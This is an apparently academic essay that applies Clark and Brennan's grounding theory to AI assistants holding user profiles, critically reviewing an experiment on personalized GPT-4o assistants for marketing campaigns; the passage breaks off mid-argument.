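# Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion and user profiles in AI assistants

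## The grounding criterion and what it costs to meet it

Grounding is the process by which people in conversation try to make sure that they have understood one another. The psychologist Herbert Clark and several co-authors developed an account of it in the 1980s. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) argued that speakers look for evidence that their partners have understood them well enough for their current purpose. How much evidence they want and how they get it depend on the purpose and the medium. An AI assistant can now start a conversation with a profile of the user, which is information it already holds and reuses across exchanges, such as personality scores, skills, work style and remembered preferences. Whether such a profile can replace any of the evidence that speakers look for is an open question.

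Suppose an assistant has a profile of a user named Maya, which shows that she scores high on conscientiousness and has worked in purchasing for nine years. She types, "Can you clean up the supplier report for Thursday?" She might want the assistant to correct the spelling, halve the length, or remove prices that the suppliers should not see. The assistant can choose the most likely reading and start work, or it can check with her first. Her scores may be a reason to do a thorough job rather than a quick one, and her work history makes it likely that she knows the report well, but neither shows what she meant by "clean up" in this request. Maya may not know what is in the profile or how the assistant interpreted her words.

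### Common ground and mutual belief

Common ground is what two parties know, believe or assume together, each taking the other to share it. Clark's chapter *Common Ground* credits the technical notion to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who drew on earlier work by David Lewis and Stephen Schiffer on common and mutual knowledge. The condition that each takes the other to share it is important but easy to overlook.

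In *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981), Clark and Marshall used a story about a Marx Brothers festival to show how two people can know the same fact and still misunderstand each other. Ann and Bob read in the early edition of the newspaper that *A Day at the Races* is playing at the Roxy that night. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*, and Bob circles the correction in red. Ann later sees the correction and his circle, but she realizes that Bob has no way of knowing she has seen it. Both now know the right film, and Ann knows that Bob knows. Yet if she asks him whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight, he will very likely think she means *A Day at the Races*, because as far as he can tell she has seen only the early edition.

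We can fix this case by adding that Bob knows that Ann knows, but we can then construct a slightly more complicated case in which that isn't enough either. So mutual knowledge of some fact *p* has an endless definition: A knows that *p*; B knows that *p*; A knows that B knows that *p*; B knows that A knows that *p*; and so on. Mutual belief has the same structure, with "believes" in place of "knows".

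Nobody can check an infinite list, and people refer to films and libraries in a second or two. Clark and Marshall, adapting an idea from Lewis, propose that people look for a single state of affairs, G, that would justify the whole list at once. Both parties must have reason to believe that G holds, G must indicate to each that the other has reason to believe it too, and G must indicate to both that *p*. In their example, Ann and Bob are looking at a candle on the table between them, and each sees the other looking. If both are paying attention at the same moment and both are rational, either could derive any line of the list, so they don't need to work through it.

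Clark and Marshall sorted the grounds that people ordinarily use into three basic kinds, plus mixtures:

- Shared surroundings ("physical copresence"). This is the candle case. The evidence is so strong that it needs only weak extra assumptions.
- Earlier talk ("linguistic copresence"). Once Ann has said that she bought a candle yesterday, she can speak of "the candle". She has to assume in addition that Bob understood her and that he can recall it.
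- Membership of the same community. Two psychiatrists can take Freud's theory of neurosis for granted. This requires that both belong to the community and that everyone in it knows the fact in question.

The mixtures combine community knowledge with one of the other two. If Ann has mentioned a candle, she can then refer to "the wick", since everybody knows that candles have wicks. Across all of these, the authors describe a trade-off in which weaker evidence requires stronger assumptions.

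Community membership gives two people common ground only if they mutually know that they share the community. Ann may know that Bob, like her, belongs to Stanford University, but if Bob does not know that she knows it, he can misread her when she says "the library" or "the president". Maya's work history looks most like this third kind of ground, and it has the same problem. The assistant has the information that she worked in purchasing, but unless she is aware of this, her position is close to Bob's at the Roxy.

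Researchers also disagree about whether the term applies to machines. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan (1998) reserved "common ground" for people, who can be mutually aware that they share knowledge, and used "shared context" when one partner was a computer. Even with that question open, one can ask whether a system gives its user evidence of how it interpreted a request, and whether it uses the evidence the user gives in return.

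### How an utterance becomes common ground

Shared surroundings, past conversations and communities account for what people can assume before they start talking. In *Contributing to Discourse*, Clark and Schaefer (1989) modeled how people add to what they share, with a speaker making a contribution to a conversation only with the partner's help. They rejected the assumption, found in many theories of discourse, that whatever a speaker says automatically counts as shared unless somebody objects.

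The standard illustration is a recorded exchange between two people whom Clark and Brennan call Alan and Barbara. Alan asks, with a stumble, whether Barbara and her husband have a car. Barbara pauses and says, "have a car?" Alan says, "Yeah." Barbara says, "No." Clark and Brennan hold that Alan's first turn produced an interrogative sentence, but that it took two more turns for him to succeed in asking Barbara anything, because she had not understood him. On a traditional view, he asked his question the moment he finished the sentence.

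The model divides a contribution into two phases. In the presentation phase, A presents an utterance to B, assuming that if B gives strong enough evidence of understanding, A can believe that B has understood. In the acceptance phase, B gives evidence that she believes she understands, assuming that once A registers this evidence, he will also believe that she understands. Alan's stumbling question is the presentation. "Have a car?" and "Yeah" belong to the acceptance, which is complete only when Barbara begins her answer and Alan does not challenge it.

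When A stops speaking, B may take herself to be in any of four states with respect to all or part of what A said:

- State 0: B did not notice that A said anything.
- State 1: B noticed that A said something, but did not hear it correctly.
- State 2: B heard it correctly, but did not understand what A meant.
- State 3: B understood what A meant.

Barbara seems to have been in state 3 for the first part of Alan's question and in state 2 for the end, which is why she repeated only the end. By repeating it as a question, she showed Alan which part had given her trouble.

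People also look for signs that they have been understood. Clark and Brennan describe three common forms of this positive evidence. The most obvious is acknowledgments, such as "uh huh", "yeah", "gosh" or a nod, which listeners mostly give without taking over the turn. The second is a relevant next turn. In one of Clark and Schaefer's recordings, a man asks how much Norman gets off, and his partner replies that it is only Friday and Monday, which shows that he took the question to be about days. If he had said "about six hundred pounds a month", the reply would have revealed a misunderstanding. The third and most basic form is continued attention. A speaker has reason to think a listener follows if she keeps looking at him in the expected way, and loses that reason if she turns away or looks puzzled.

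Waiting for complaints is not enough, because a listener can only complain about trouble she has noticed. Clark and Schaefer imagine Ann telling Bob, "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may think Ann means Diane, or that Connie is leaving her husband. Either interpretation is sensible, so he has nothing to object to, and from then on their beliefs diverge. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, add a social reason. A listener who admits she is lost may offend the speaker or look incompetent, and she makes extra work for both, so she is under some pressure to let things pass and even to feign understanding.

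Brennan gives a clearer example from computing. A user named Don copies two files, one after the other, into what he believes is a directory called "public". No such directory exists, so the system saves the first file under that name and then overwrites it with the second. Both commands are legal and produce no error message, so Don doesn't discover the problem until he looks for his files later. Only positive evidence of how the system had interpreted the command, such as the name and type of the target, could have warned him in time.

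Clark and Brennan argue that some kinds of positive evidence need no separate presentation, which keeps the demand for evidence from starting an endless regress. Otherwise, Alan would have to show that he had understood Barbara's "uh huh", Barbara would have to show that she had understood that, and so on. Continued attention involves no words, and a relevant next turn gives evidence about the last contribution while starting the next one. In one of their examples, a caller reads out part of a book number, the other person repeats it, the caller says "yes", and the other says "thanks very much". By then the conversation has moved on, and neither person is waiting for further evidence.

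The computer scientist David Traum was only partly satisfied with Clark and Schaefer's model. In *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*, he questioned a further principle of theirs, that each acceptance needs weaker evidence than the one before it, by asking how anyone could tell when little evidence was needed and when none was. In his own model, he stipulates that an acknowledgment needs no acknowledgment. He also doubted that a next turn is always strong evidence of understanding, since a person may carry on obliviously. He proposed asking whether the new utterance would have been just as relevant if the previous one had never occurred. If so, it is weak evidence. A short answer to a question is stronger evidence because it would make no sense on its own. Traum's criticism weakens the claim that the model can run in a working system more than it weakens the model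 as a description of human conversation, and his test is useful well beyond the case for which he devised it.

### What counts as well enough

Understanding is never perfect, so people in a conversation need a standard for when it is good enough, which Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. A contribution meets it when the speaker and listeners mutually believe that the listeners "have understood what the contributor meant to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Strictly, grounding is the joint process by which they try to reach that mutual belief.

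Correct understanding by the listener is not enough to meet the criterion. If the assistant guesses right about Maya's report but she has no sign that it did, the two have not met it. But the definition sets no fixed level of precision. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs give the example of somebody explaining where he lives. A listener who has to drive there will want every turn made clear, while one making small talk at a party will let most of the details pass.

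In Brennan's example, how much evidence a sender needs that his message has succeeded depends on his purpose. Don writes to his colleague Michael to suggest lunch at a certain restaurant at one o'clock. He needs strong evidence that Michael is coming if he hates waiting alone in public, but much less if he will be sitting at the bar anyway.

Purpose also determines which part of an utterance needs care. When the exact words matter, people repeat them. In British calls to directory enquiries, customers read the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time. When it matters which object the speaker means, people split the utterance and make sure the listener has identified the object before they continue. An expert helping a novice assemble a pump would name a part, wait for "okay", and only then explain where it went. The two people in a conversation can also have different standards.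 A father teaching a game to a five-year-old may keep testing the boy's understanding long after the boy thinks he understands.

Maya's request could require almost any standard of understanding. A misreading is a nuisance if she wants a rough draft that she will go over herself, but if the assistant is going to email the result to the suppliers, a misreading about the prices could be serious and she could not take it back. The wording of her request and her profile are the same in both cases. Brennan concluded that the voice systems of the 1990s, which might mistake "read" for "delete", should ask for confirmation before carrying out a risky command.

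### Least collaborative effort

Giving evidence of understanding takes work, and people avoid work where they can. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs proposed that the parties to a conversation try to minimize their joint effort, which is the work both do from the start of a contribution until both have accepted it. Under this principle of least collaborative effort, a sloppy phrase can be efficient if the partner can fix it easily. Speakers often depart from an older principle, that they should spend as little effort as they can on an utterance the listener will understand at once. They start badly and correct themselves, they say "what's his name" and let the other person supply the name, and sometimes they know too little about the listener to find the right words.

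Their evidence came from eight pairs of Stanford students who sat on either side of a screen. Each student had the same twelve cards with abstract figures from the Chinese puzzle game Tangram. One student, the director, described the figures in a set order so that the other, the matcher, could put hers in the same order, and each pair did this six times. Directors averaged 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director first said that a figure "looks like a person who's ice skating", with two arms out in front, and ended up calling it "the ice skater". The simplest exchange, in which the director names the figure and the matcher says okay, accounted for 18% of placements in the first round and 84% in the last.

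The sample is small and the figures are deliberately strange, so the result is not a reason to expect a fivefold saving in ordinary talk. The saving came from the stock of descriptions that both partners had accepted by the sixth round. Earlier experiments by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, which Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite, found that people shorten their repeated descriptions less when they speak into a tape recorder than when a listener can answer. The shortening evidently depends partly on the listener's replies, and not only on familiarity with the figures.

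What counts as effort depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight properties, which they call constraints, that a medium may have or lack. When one is missing, people have to use other ways of grounding. Their examples include face-to-face talk, the telephone, email and letters. Clark and Brennan wrote long before chat assistants existed, but their definitions are easy enough to apply to them.

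| Constraint | What it means | Typed chat with an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Copresence | Both parties share the same physical surroundings | No, though both may have the same document |
| Visibility | Each can see the other | No |
| Audibility | They communicate by speaking | No |
| Cotemporality | B receives a message at roughly the time A produces it | Mostly; the answer appears as the assistant writes it, while the user's message arrives whole |
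| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | No; the assistant gets nothing until the user presses send |
| Sequentiality | Turns cannot get out of order | Yes, within one conversation |
| Reviewability | B can go back over A's messages | Yes |
| Revisability | A can revise a message privately before B gets it | Yes |

Chat therefore has the three properties that Clark and Brennan gave to typing between two terminals (cotemporality, sequentiality and reviewability), and the revisability of email. None of their seven media has all four. Chat makes composing and rereading easy, but it is poorly suited to the small signals that people exchange while somebody is still talking.

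### Who pays when one side writes almost instantly

Clark and Brennan also list eleven costs. The first two fall on the speaker, the next two on the addressee, and the rest on both. The last column compares each cost in typed chat with the same cost in face-to-face conversation between two people.

| Cost | What it covers | Who pays | In typed chat with an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Planning and rewording an utterance | Speaker | Very low for the assistant; the user still has to work out what to ask |
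| Production | Speaking, typing or writing it | Speaker | Higher for the user, who types; very low for the assistant |
| Reception | Listening or reading, and waiting | Addressee | Higher for the user, and it grows with the length of the answer |
| Understanding | Making sense of words and context | Addressee | Higher for both, without tone of voice or shared surroundings |
| Start-up | Getting the partner's attention | Both | Low; the assistant is always available |
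| Delay | Holding an utterance back to plan it | Both | Lower; the user can think for ten minutes without giving offense |
| Asynchrony | Losing precise timing | Both | Higher; there is no "uh huh" in the middle of an answer |
| Speaker change | Handing over the turn | Both | Higher; each handover costs the user some reading and some typing |
| Display | Pointing, showing, looking | Both | Higher for gestures; low for a document that the user can attach |
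| Fault | The consequences of a mistake | Both | Higher when the assistant does a lot of work on one misreading |
| Repair | Putting the mistake right | Both | Low for the assistant, which can rewrite in seconds; the user has to spot the mistake and explain it |

These costs have no unit, and Clark and Brennan warn that they are not independent of one another, so one can say whether a cost rises or falls, but not by how much. When two people type to each other, both put effort into typing and reading. With an assistant, nearly all the human effort is the user's, so joint effort comes close to meaning the user's effort. Brennan noticed something similar in the 1990s, writing that most of the responsibility for keeping things on track fell to users.

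Grounding takes effort even when writing is easy, because somebody still has to read. Clark and Brennan discuss a study by Philip Cohen in which tutors explained how to assemble a pump, some by telephone and some by keyboard. On the telephone, tutors had the student identify a part before they said what to do with it. At the keyboard, they put both steps into one message. Clark and Brennan explain that when changing speakers takes more effort, people do more in each turn and look for evidence of understanding less often. They expected more misunderstandings as a result, though they inferred this from the effort involved rather than from a count of errors. The same pressure exists in chat, where an assistant can produce six paragraphs as easily as one and the user may not have a chance to object until she has read them.

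The assistant can then choose between acting and checking by comparing what Maya would expect to lose from each. Let *p* be the chance that its best reading of her request is wrong, *f* what she loses if it is wrong (such as the time spent reading the bad draft, spotting the trouble and explaining it), and *q* what she loses by answering a clarifying question, which the assistant asks before acting to find out what she meant. If the question settles the matter, asking is better whenever *q* is less than *p* times *f*. For example, if the question takes her 15 seconds and a wrong draft takes three minutes, asking is better when the chance of error is above one in twelve, or about 8%. If a misreading would send confidential prices to suppliers, *f* is so large that asking is better at almost any *p*. A profile would affect this comparison mainly by lowering *p*.

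The sum omits the evidence that a finished draft provides, though. The draft is itself a relevant next turn, so it shows how the assistant took the request. If the assistant acts without asking, Maya gets that evidence later and has to inspect the document to find it. That may be reasonable if a misreading shows on the first page, but she could more easily miss a column of prices that was deleted without notice.

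### Requests, answers and two kinds of profile

In a chat, the assistant has to understand what the user asked for, and the user has to understand what the assistant wrote back. The assistant can give evidence that it understood the request by paraphrasing it, asking a clarifying question or producing work that fits it. Evidence that the answer was understood has to come from a user like Maya, but a chat gives her few ways to supply it and little reason to bother.

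If she reads the answer and closes the window, the assistant is in the same position as someone whose email goes unanswered. Clark and Brennan point out that after such a silence she could be in any of the four states: she never saw the message, did not take it in, took it in without understanding it, or understood it and had nothing to add. If she types something else, Traum's test applies. "Now book a room for Thursday" would make just as much sense if the assistant had never touched the report, so it is very weak evidence that she understood the changes. "Put the second table back" makes sense only from someone who has seen what the assistant did, so it is stronger evidence.

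Acceptance is also different from agreement. In Clark's usage, to accept an utterance is to give evidence of having understood it. Agreement also requires consent to what was proposed. Michael may understand Don's invitation perfectly and still decline it because he has a deadline at one o'clock. The two are so easy to confuse that Traum replaced "acceptance" with "acknowledge" in his own model. If the assistant suggests cutting the appendix and Maya writes, "I see why you'd cut it", she has accepted the suggestion in Clark's sense but has not agreed to cut the appendix.

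The assistant in the opening case has material for two kinds of profile. Maya's personality scores make up a trait profile, a set of psychometric results such as reasoning ability or the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Her nine years in purchasing are evidence for a knowledge profile, which covers what a user knows or can do in the subject at hand. A knowledge profile clearly fits Clark and Marshall's scheme. If Maya and the assistant both take her to be a purchasing specialist, the assistant can write "framework agreement" without explaining it, much as one psychiatrist can mention Freud to another. This mostly helps the assistant write its answers.

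A trait score cannot work as a shared community does, because there is no body of facts that conscientious people all know and expect one another to know. The score might instead affect the grounding criterion, if careful people want more checking before an assistant goes ahead. Or it might change how likely one reading of "clean up" is compared with another. Both are guesses about how people with a given score tend to behave, and they are only as good as the link between the score and what this user wants on this occasion.

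## The view that a profile supplies common ground

Maya's nine years in purchasing are the best support for the view that a profile can supply common ground. People infer a lot about what a stranger knows from a job, a home town or a hobby, and they usually start talking on that basis without checking many of their inferences. An assistant with her work history could do the same, in which case the two of them would have finished some of their grounding before her first message.

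In a randomized experiment, three business-school researchers, Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl, found that people produced better marketing campaigns when their assistant had a profile of them. They concluded that personalization "builds common ground and shared partner models". Their study bears on the view more directly than any experiment on human conversation can, but better campaigns are weak evidence of common ground.

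### What people infer from a job or a home town

In *Common Ground*, Clark imagines meeting a woman named Ann at a party and learning that she loves classical music. He at once assumes that she knows the many things such enthusiasts know. Once they have established that they are both enthusiasts, they can discuss operas without explaining them.

How much a person can infer about what a community member knows depends on whether he belongs to the community too. Clark distinguishes inside information, the particular facts that members expect one another to know, from outside information, the kinds of facts that outsiders expect members to know. If Ann is an ophthalmologist and he isn't, he can assume that she knows about eye diseases, but he could not list many of them himself.

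This distinction helps the case for profiles. Most people who learn that Maya works in purchasing gain only outside information, for instance that she must know about supplier contracts. A language model has learned from the writing of many professions, so an assistant can use a purchasing specialist's vocabulary as soon as it has reason to think she will recognize it. Few human colleagues could do this in fields as different as purchasing and ophthalmology.

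Clark's account of what individuals act on also supports this view. Common ground belongs to the pair, but neither person can look into the other's mind, so each acts on a private belief about what they share. Clark might think that he and his son both take a shell for a snail shell, while his son thinks they both take it for a conch. They will carry on until one of them says something that exposes the difference. A defender of profiles can argue that an assistant need not do better than this. If people get by on reasonable guesses about what they share, the defender can say, a work history gives the assistant a better guess than most strangers have.

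People also communicate without feedback. A newspaper reporter imagines who her readers are, estimates what they know, and writes accordingly, and most of them understand her. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, called this fitting of an utterance to its listeners "audience design". Maya's profile would tell an assistant far more about her than the reporter knows about her readers. But Clark and Murphy had in mind what listeners are thinking and believing at the moment of speaking, and a work history contains nothing that recent.

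The main difficulty, as with Bob at the Roxy, is that a shared community only helps if both people know they share it. Clark holds that people ordinarily treat something as common ground only when they believe they have a proper shared basis for it. He gives the example of a father and son who each believe they have an understanding that the father will be home at six. The father relies on a note the son never read, and the son relies on a different note the father never got. They happen to agree, but neither has a good reason to think so. Maya and the assistant could easily end up in the same position. It uses purchasing terms because of a file she has never seen, and she accepts them because she supposes every assistant talks like that.

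People can easily get around this by introducing one another. When a host says, "This is Priya, she's an eye surgeon too," the sentence gives about as much information as a short profile, but both guests hear it and each sees the other hearing it. A company that puts a profile into an assistant's instructions is more like a host who briefs one guest in private, because the user doesn't see the assistant receive it.

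A defender can fix this by requiring that the user be able to see the profile. Suppose Maya types "I work in purchasing" on a settings page that tells her the assistant will read it. She and the assistant then both have this information, each has reason to think the other has it, and it indicates what she is likely to know. This meets Lewis's conditions for a shared basis, if an assistant can be said to have reasons. I think this is the version of the view worth defending. It is narrower than it first sounds, because it covers only the knowledge that goes with her profession and requires a profile she knows about.

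### How New Yorkers recognized one another

In *References in conversations between experts and novices* (1987), Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark studied how people handle differences in this kind of knowledge. They had pairs of people arrange pictures of New York City landmarks by talking about them. Some participants knew the city and others did not. The task resembles the Tangram experiment, except that these pictures had established names that only some people knew. A New Yorker can say "the Chrysler Building" to another New Yorker, but may need to describe the shape of the roof to somebody who has never been there.

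The partners assessed each other's expertise almost immediately and adjusted their names, descriptions and perspectives accordingly. The experts also taught the novices new names as they went along, which made later references more efficient. *Coordinating beliefs in conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) lists the study among several that found the same drop in effort over repeated references.

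These results give the view some support. The New York pairs cared which community their partner belonged to, used that information as soon as they had it, and saved work by doing so. With a profile, they could have had it from the outset.

But the partners got this information quickly from the conversation itself. Suppose one says "the Chrysler Building" and the other replies "got it". The first learns that the second knows the building, the second learns that the first uses its name, and each can tell that the other has noticed. If the second instead asks "what does that look like?", both can tell that the second doesn't know the building. Either reply takes only a few words, helps them find the picture and makes what the second partner knows mutual knowledge. A profile would save little time here. It would also be less specific, because a New Yorker who doesn't know one building can ask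 about that one, whereas the label "New Yorker" implies that he knows them all.

Professional expertise may take longer to show than knowledge of landmarks. Maya could exchange several messages about a report before her writing showed that she was a specialist, so a profile is more likely to save effort in her case. Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl chose a task closer to Maya's.

### How the researchers built the profiles

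They used Prolific, an online platform, to recruit US workers who reported experience in design, marketing or product management. They then built a profile of each person in four steps.

1. **Tests.** Participants answered questionnaires on the Big Five traits, their mood and their appetite for learning new skills. They also solved 13 reasoning puzzles, took a test of emotional intelligence, and did two creativity tasks. In one they listed ten words as unlike one another as possible, and in the other they thought up new uses for an ice tray and a brick.
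2. **A summary of the scores.** OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote about 200 words on how the person's characteristics combined to shape their creative thinking.
3. **An interview.** A chatbot asked up to ten questions, one at a time, about matters such as marketing experience, the use of data in decisions, and ways of persuading skeptical audiences. It based each question on the previous answer. GPT-4o then condensed the conversation into 200 to 250 words on the person's expertise, approach to problems, values and style of collaboration.
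4. **The system prompt.** The researchers put both summaries into the system prompt, which is the text a developer gives a model before the user's first message. They instructed the assistant to use the test summary for its tone and level of detail. It was to use the interview summary to build on the person's expertise and to decide when to challenge and when to support.

The assistant also ran on GPT-4o, which is much weaker than the models people use now. Every version had the same company description, starting idea and guidance. The guidance was to ask single, focused questions, build on what the user contributed, and confirm alignment before moving on, so the researchers had asked even the generic assistant to do a good deal of grounding.

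Of the 331 people in the analysis, 116 worked with the generic assistant and 114 with an assistant that had their own profile. The other 101 were in an arm that the researchers call "partially personalized". The name suggests a thinner profile, but these people worked with an assistant that had the complete profile of somebody else in the study. (The abstract gives the last two group sizes the wrong way round.)

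Everyone had to write a campaign of 300 to 400 words for a fictional company selling lab-grown ribeye steak. It needed five parts, from the product's positioning to the measures of success. They spent an average of 19 minutes on it and sent the assistant about six messages.

The researchers recruited 461 people and dropped 130, half of them for using a different AI tool. Some of those people must have chosen the different tool after assignment to an arm, so dropping them could have made the arms slightly less comparable.

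### What changed when the assistant had a profile

GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored each campaign from 1 to 10 against a detailed rubric. Campaigns by people whose assistant had their own profile scored an estimated 0.59 points higher (β) than campaigns by people with the generic assistant. The table shows this and several other differences from the generic-assistant group.

| Measure | Own profile | Another person's profile |
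|---|---|---|
| Quality, scored by GPT-4o-mini | +0.59 | +0.56 |
| Quality, average of four smaller models | +0.35 | +0.34 |
| Quality, average of three larger models | +0.36 | +0.26 (not significant) |
| Rating from head-to-head comparisons by a model | +79.7 | +38.6 (not significant) |
| Messages the user sent | −2.3 | −2.4 |
| Share of replies that a model judged to be personalized | +0.26 | +0.20 |

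An earlier report on the work, Kelley and Riedl (2025), in *CreativityBot*, covered 173 people and had no arm with other people's profiles. In that report, the benefit of personalization was 1.95 points, minus 0.16 for each marketing skill that a model found in the person's interview. The benefit was therefore about half a point for someone with the average of 8.9 skills, and zero at around 12. Personalization seems to have helped people with little marketing background and to have had no effect, or a slightly negative one, on the most skilled.

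The conversations also changed. The researchers used a model to sort turns mainly into "act" turns, which deliver or request something such as a draft of the campaign message, and "coordinate" turns, which organize the work, for example by asking what the other party thinks of a strategy. The assistant with the user's own profile produced more act turns than the generic one (β = 0.49) and fewer coordinate turns (β = −0.35). Users did the opposite, producing fewer act turns (β = −0.13) and more coordinate turns (β = 0.19). Kelley and his co-authors describe a reversal in which the generic assistant mostly asked and its user answered, while the user of the personalized assistant did more of the asking.

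The researchers also compared the replies as embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar content near one another. In the second half of a conversation, the generic assistant's replies were 41% closer to where the personalized assistant had begun than to where it had begun itself. Kelley and his co-authors infer that a profile provides at the start what a generic assistant can reach only through a long exchange. But the two assistants' replies then moved in significantly different directions and did not end up in the same place.

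This result fits the view best. If a profile supplies common ground, the conversation should start with more already understood, and people should need fewer messages.

Finally, the researchers used a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the part that runs through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. They tested three such variables, taken from a theory of how groups think together.

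| Path | What the researchers measured | Effect through this path |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The campaign's length, how many required parts it had, and its marketing terms | 0.21 (p = 0.07) |
| Attention | Joint work on ideas, the complexity of the assistant's replies, strategic guidance, and delegation | 0.29 (p < 0.001) |
| Reasoning | Users' ratings of the feedback and help they got, their confidence in the tool, and similar questions | 0.20 (p < 0.001) |

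In their abstract, the researchers credit all three paths, but the memory path was not significant in the main analysis. It became significant (0.24, p = 0.01) only when they pooled both profile arms, counting people who had a stranger's profile as personalized. Taken one at a time, the three effects add up to 0.70, more than the total effect of 0.59, so they must overlap. The researchers also had no control over the intermediate variables, and people who would have produced a good campaign anyway may have given the assistant higher ratings.

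### From better campaigns to common ground

Profiles probably improve quality, but the overall gain may be smaller than the estimated 0.59. That estimate compares people who sent the same number of messages, although having a profile led people to send fewer. People who sent more messages tended to score higher, by about 0.06 points per message, so a rough correction lowers the overall benefit to about 0.45.

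Human judges also favored the personalized campaigns less strongly than the models did. The researchers had 200 managers, consultants and market researchers compare 100 of the campaigns in pairs. The judges' choices agreed fairly well with the model's (r = 0.72) and leaned toward the personalized campaigns, but the difference between the arms was not significant (p = 0.14). The difference was also not significant when a model scored all the campaigns using the same simple question the judges had answered.

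The results from the arm with other people's profiles are much harder to reconcile with the view. If the profile worked by telling the assistant about this user, a stranger's profile should have worked worse, but by GPT-4o-mini's scores it worked almost exactly as well. The researchers also found no statistically significant difference between the replies in the two profile arms (p = 0.49). However, the estimates are imprecise enough that they could be missing a true difference of about 0.4 points in either direction, and the larger models and the head-to-head comparisons tended to favor people's own profiles. Participants in the arm with strangers' profiles also happened to be better educated, which may have raised its scores; 43% had master's degrees or doctorates, compared with 24% in the own-profile arm.

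A defender could reply that knowledge based on a community is generic. Everybody in the study had worked in a related field, so a stranger's profile might still have placed the user in roughly the right community. I doubt this is enough, because the participants were split about equally among marketing experts, product experts, and people who were neither. With profiles handed out at random, only about one person in three would have received a profile from their own group.

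A simpler explanation for most of the results is that an assistant with any profile in its prompt wrote more and asked fewer questions, and users kept more of what it wrote. In the generic arm, 80.5% of the words in the final campaign differed from the assistant's version, compared with 64.5% in the own-profile arm. Models also tend to score AI-written campaigns well, and about 80% of the campaigns the AI produced alone were rated high quality. This would explain the higher scores, the shorter conversations and the success of strangers' profiles. It might even explain the 41% result, because every conversation in the study moved from open-ended brainstorming toward writing content, and an assistant that starts writing sooner will look further along.

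Kelley and his co-authors did test some alternative explanations. Before the experiment, they had a model write campaigns from both kinds of prompt with no human involved, and found no significant difference in quality. That counts against the idea that a profile makes the model a better writer, but not against the idea that it makes the model write sooner. They also found that users' trust in the assistant did not explain the benefit. Users in the own-profile arm engaged a little less critically with its replies, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08).

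The researchers did not measure common ground. They had participants rate the assistant's usefulness and say whether it seemed tailored to them, but did not ask what participants believed the assistant knew about them, or check whether participants and the assistant understood messages the same way. The closest measure of understanding is the share of turns in which the user or the assistant asked for clarification, corrected a mistake, repeated a request, disagreed or abruptly changed the subject. If a profile supplied common ground, users should have had fewer misunderstandings to correct. But their rate of such turns was similar whichever assistant they had, and was 8.9% in the own-profile arm. The assistant's rate was lower when it had a profile, mainly because it asked fewer clarifying questions. It may have needed less information from users, or it may have learned less about what they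 meant.

The users' extra coordinate turns are also difficult to reconcile with the view. The researchers' examples include "make it shorter" and a request for another paragraph in the conclusion. By Traum's test, these are fairly good evidence of understanding, since they make sense only from somebody who has seen the draft. Users of the personalized assistant were therefore still giving it evidence of understanding during the conversation, by reacting to drafts.

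People can do better work with a partner who suits them, even if they share no more common ground with that partner. MIT Sloan describes an experiment with more than 1,200 people in which Sinan Aral and Harang Ju studied how to match an AI agent's personality to its user. Aral compares this to putting complementary personalities together in a human team. He and Ju founded a company that develops such technology, so they have a commercial interest in the idea, but the comparison is reasonable. Such a match could work even if the user never learned of it.

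In *Unconfounding Common Ground* (1997), the psychologist Boaz Keysar argued that many experiments on common ground support a simpler theory, in which people merely use the information they have. To show an effect of common ground, an experimenter has to keep the information the same and vary only whether it is common. Kelley and his co-authors varied the information. The assistant had a profile in two arms and none in the third, and they did not set out in any arm to make the profile something that user and assistant both knew they shared. By Keysar's standard, even a large and certain gain in quality would show that profiles are useful to an assistant, but not whether they became common ground.

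The interview is a harder case because it is itself a conversation. What people tell an interviewer is closer to Clark and Marshall's second kind of ground, earlier talk, than to anything a test score provides. A participant who told the interviewing chatbot that she had run three product launches knew she had said so. But the assistant was a different chatbot, and the researchers didn't describe to her what it could do, so she could not be sure that it had received her answers. People in the generic arm had done the same interview, and some may have wrongly assumed that their assistant had read it.

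One also cannot separate the interview's contribution from that of the test scores, since every profile contained both. The researchers ran a simulation to see which characteristics changed the assistant's replies most. Learning goals, approach to problem solving and core values made the largest differences, and the last two come from the interview. In the actual conversations, the assistant referred most often to conscientiousness, marketing experience and openness, but neither this nor the simulation result shows what improved the campaigns.

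The test summaries of different people were very similar as texts, with an average similarity of 0.89 on a scale where 1 means identical in content. The interview summaries were less alike, at 0.69. Giving somebody a stranger's profile therefore changed the test half little and the interview half much more, so the swap is a better test of whether the interview has to be one's own than of whether the scores do. Adding one arm with only the scores and another with only the interview would have separated the effects of the two halves.

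## The view that common ground needs evidence from both sides

The assistants in the marketing experiment had information about their users, but the researchers did not arrange for the users to know this. On a rival view, that rules out common ground however good the campaigns were. The argument starts from the grounding criterion, which requires mutual belief:

1. A request meets the criterion only when the user and the assistant mutually believe that the assistant has understood it well enough for their current purpose.
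2. Mutual belief needs a basis that is open to both of them, and only the assistant holds the profile.
3. Evidence that the assistant has understood a request has to depend on how it took that request, and the profile dates from before the user made it.
4. So a profile cannot meet the criterion, however accurate it is.

The same reasoning applies to the assistant's answers. Maya's profile cannot show that she has understood what the assistant wrote to her.

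The argument consists of two independent objections. The first is that only the assistant has the profile, which a company could change by showing it to users. The second is that the profile is older than the request, which would remain true even if users could see it. A critic who makes both objections can still accept that profiles help an assistant guess well, because the conclusion is only that a good guess is not yet common ground.

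### Mutual knowledge and a test score

Philosophers have defined mutual knowledge in two ways, as Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing Ideas about Reference*, point out. Stephen Schiffer (1972) treated it as the endless list of A knowing that B knows that A knows, and so on. David Lewis (1969) treated it as reflexive, meaning that the shared belief includes itself. In Clark and Bangerter's version of Lewis's idea, A takes *p* to be common ground with B when A has information that:

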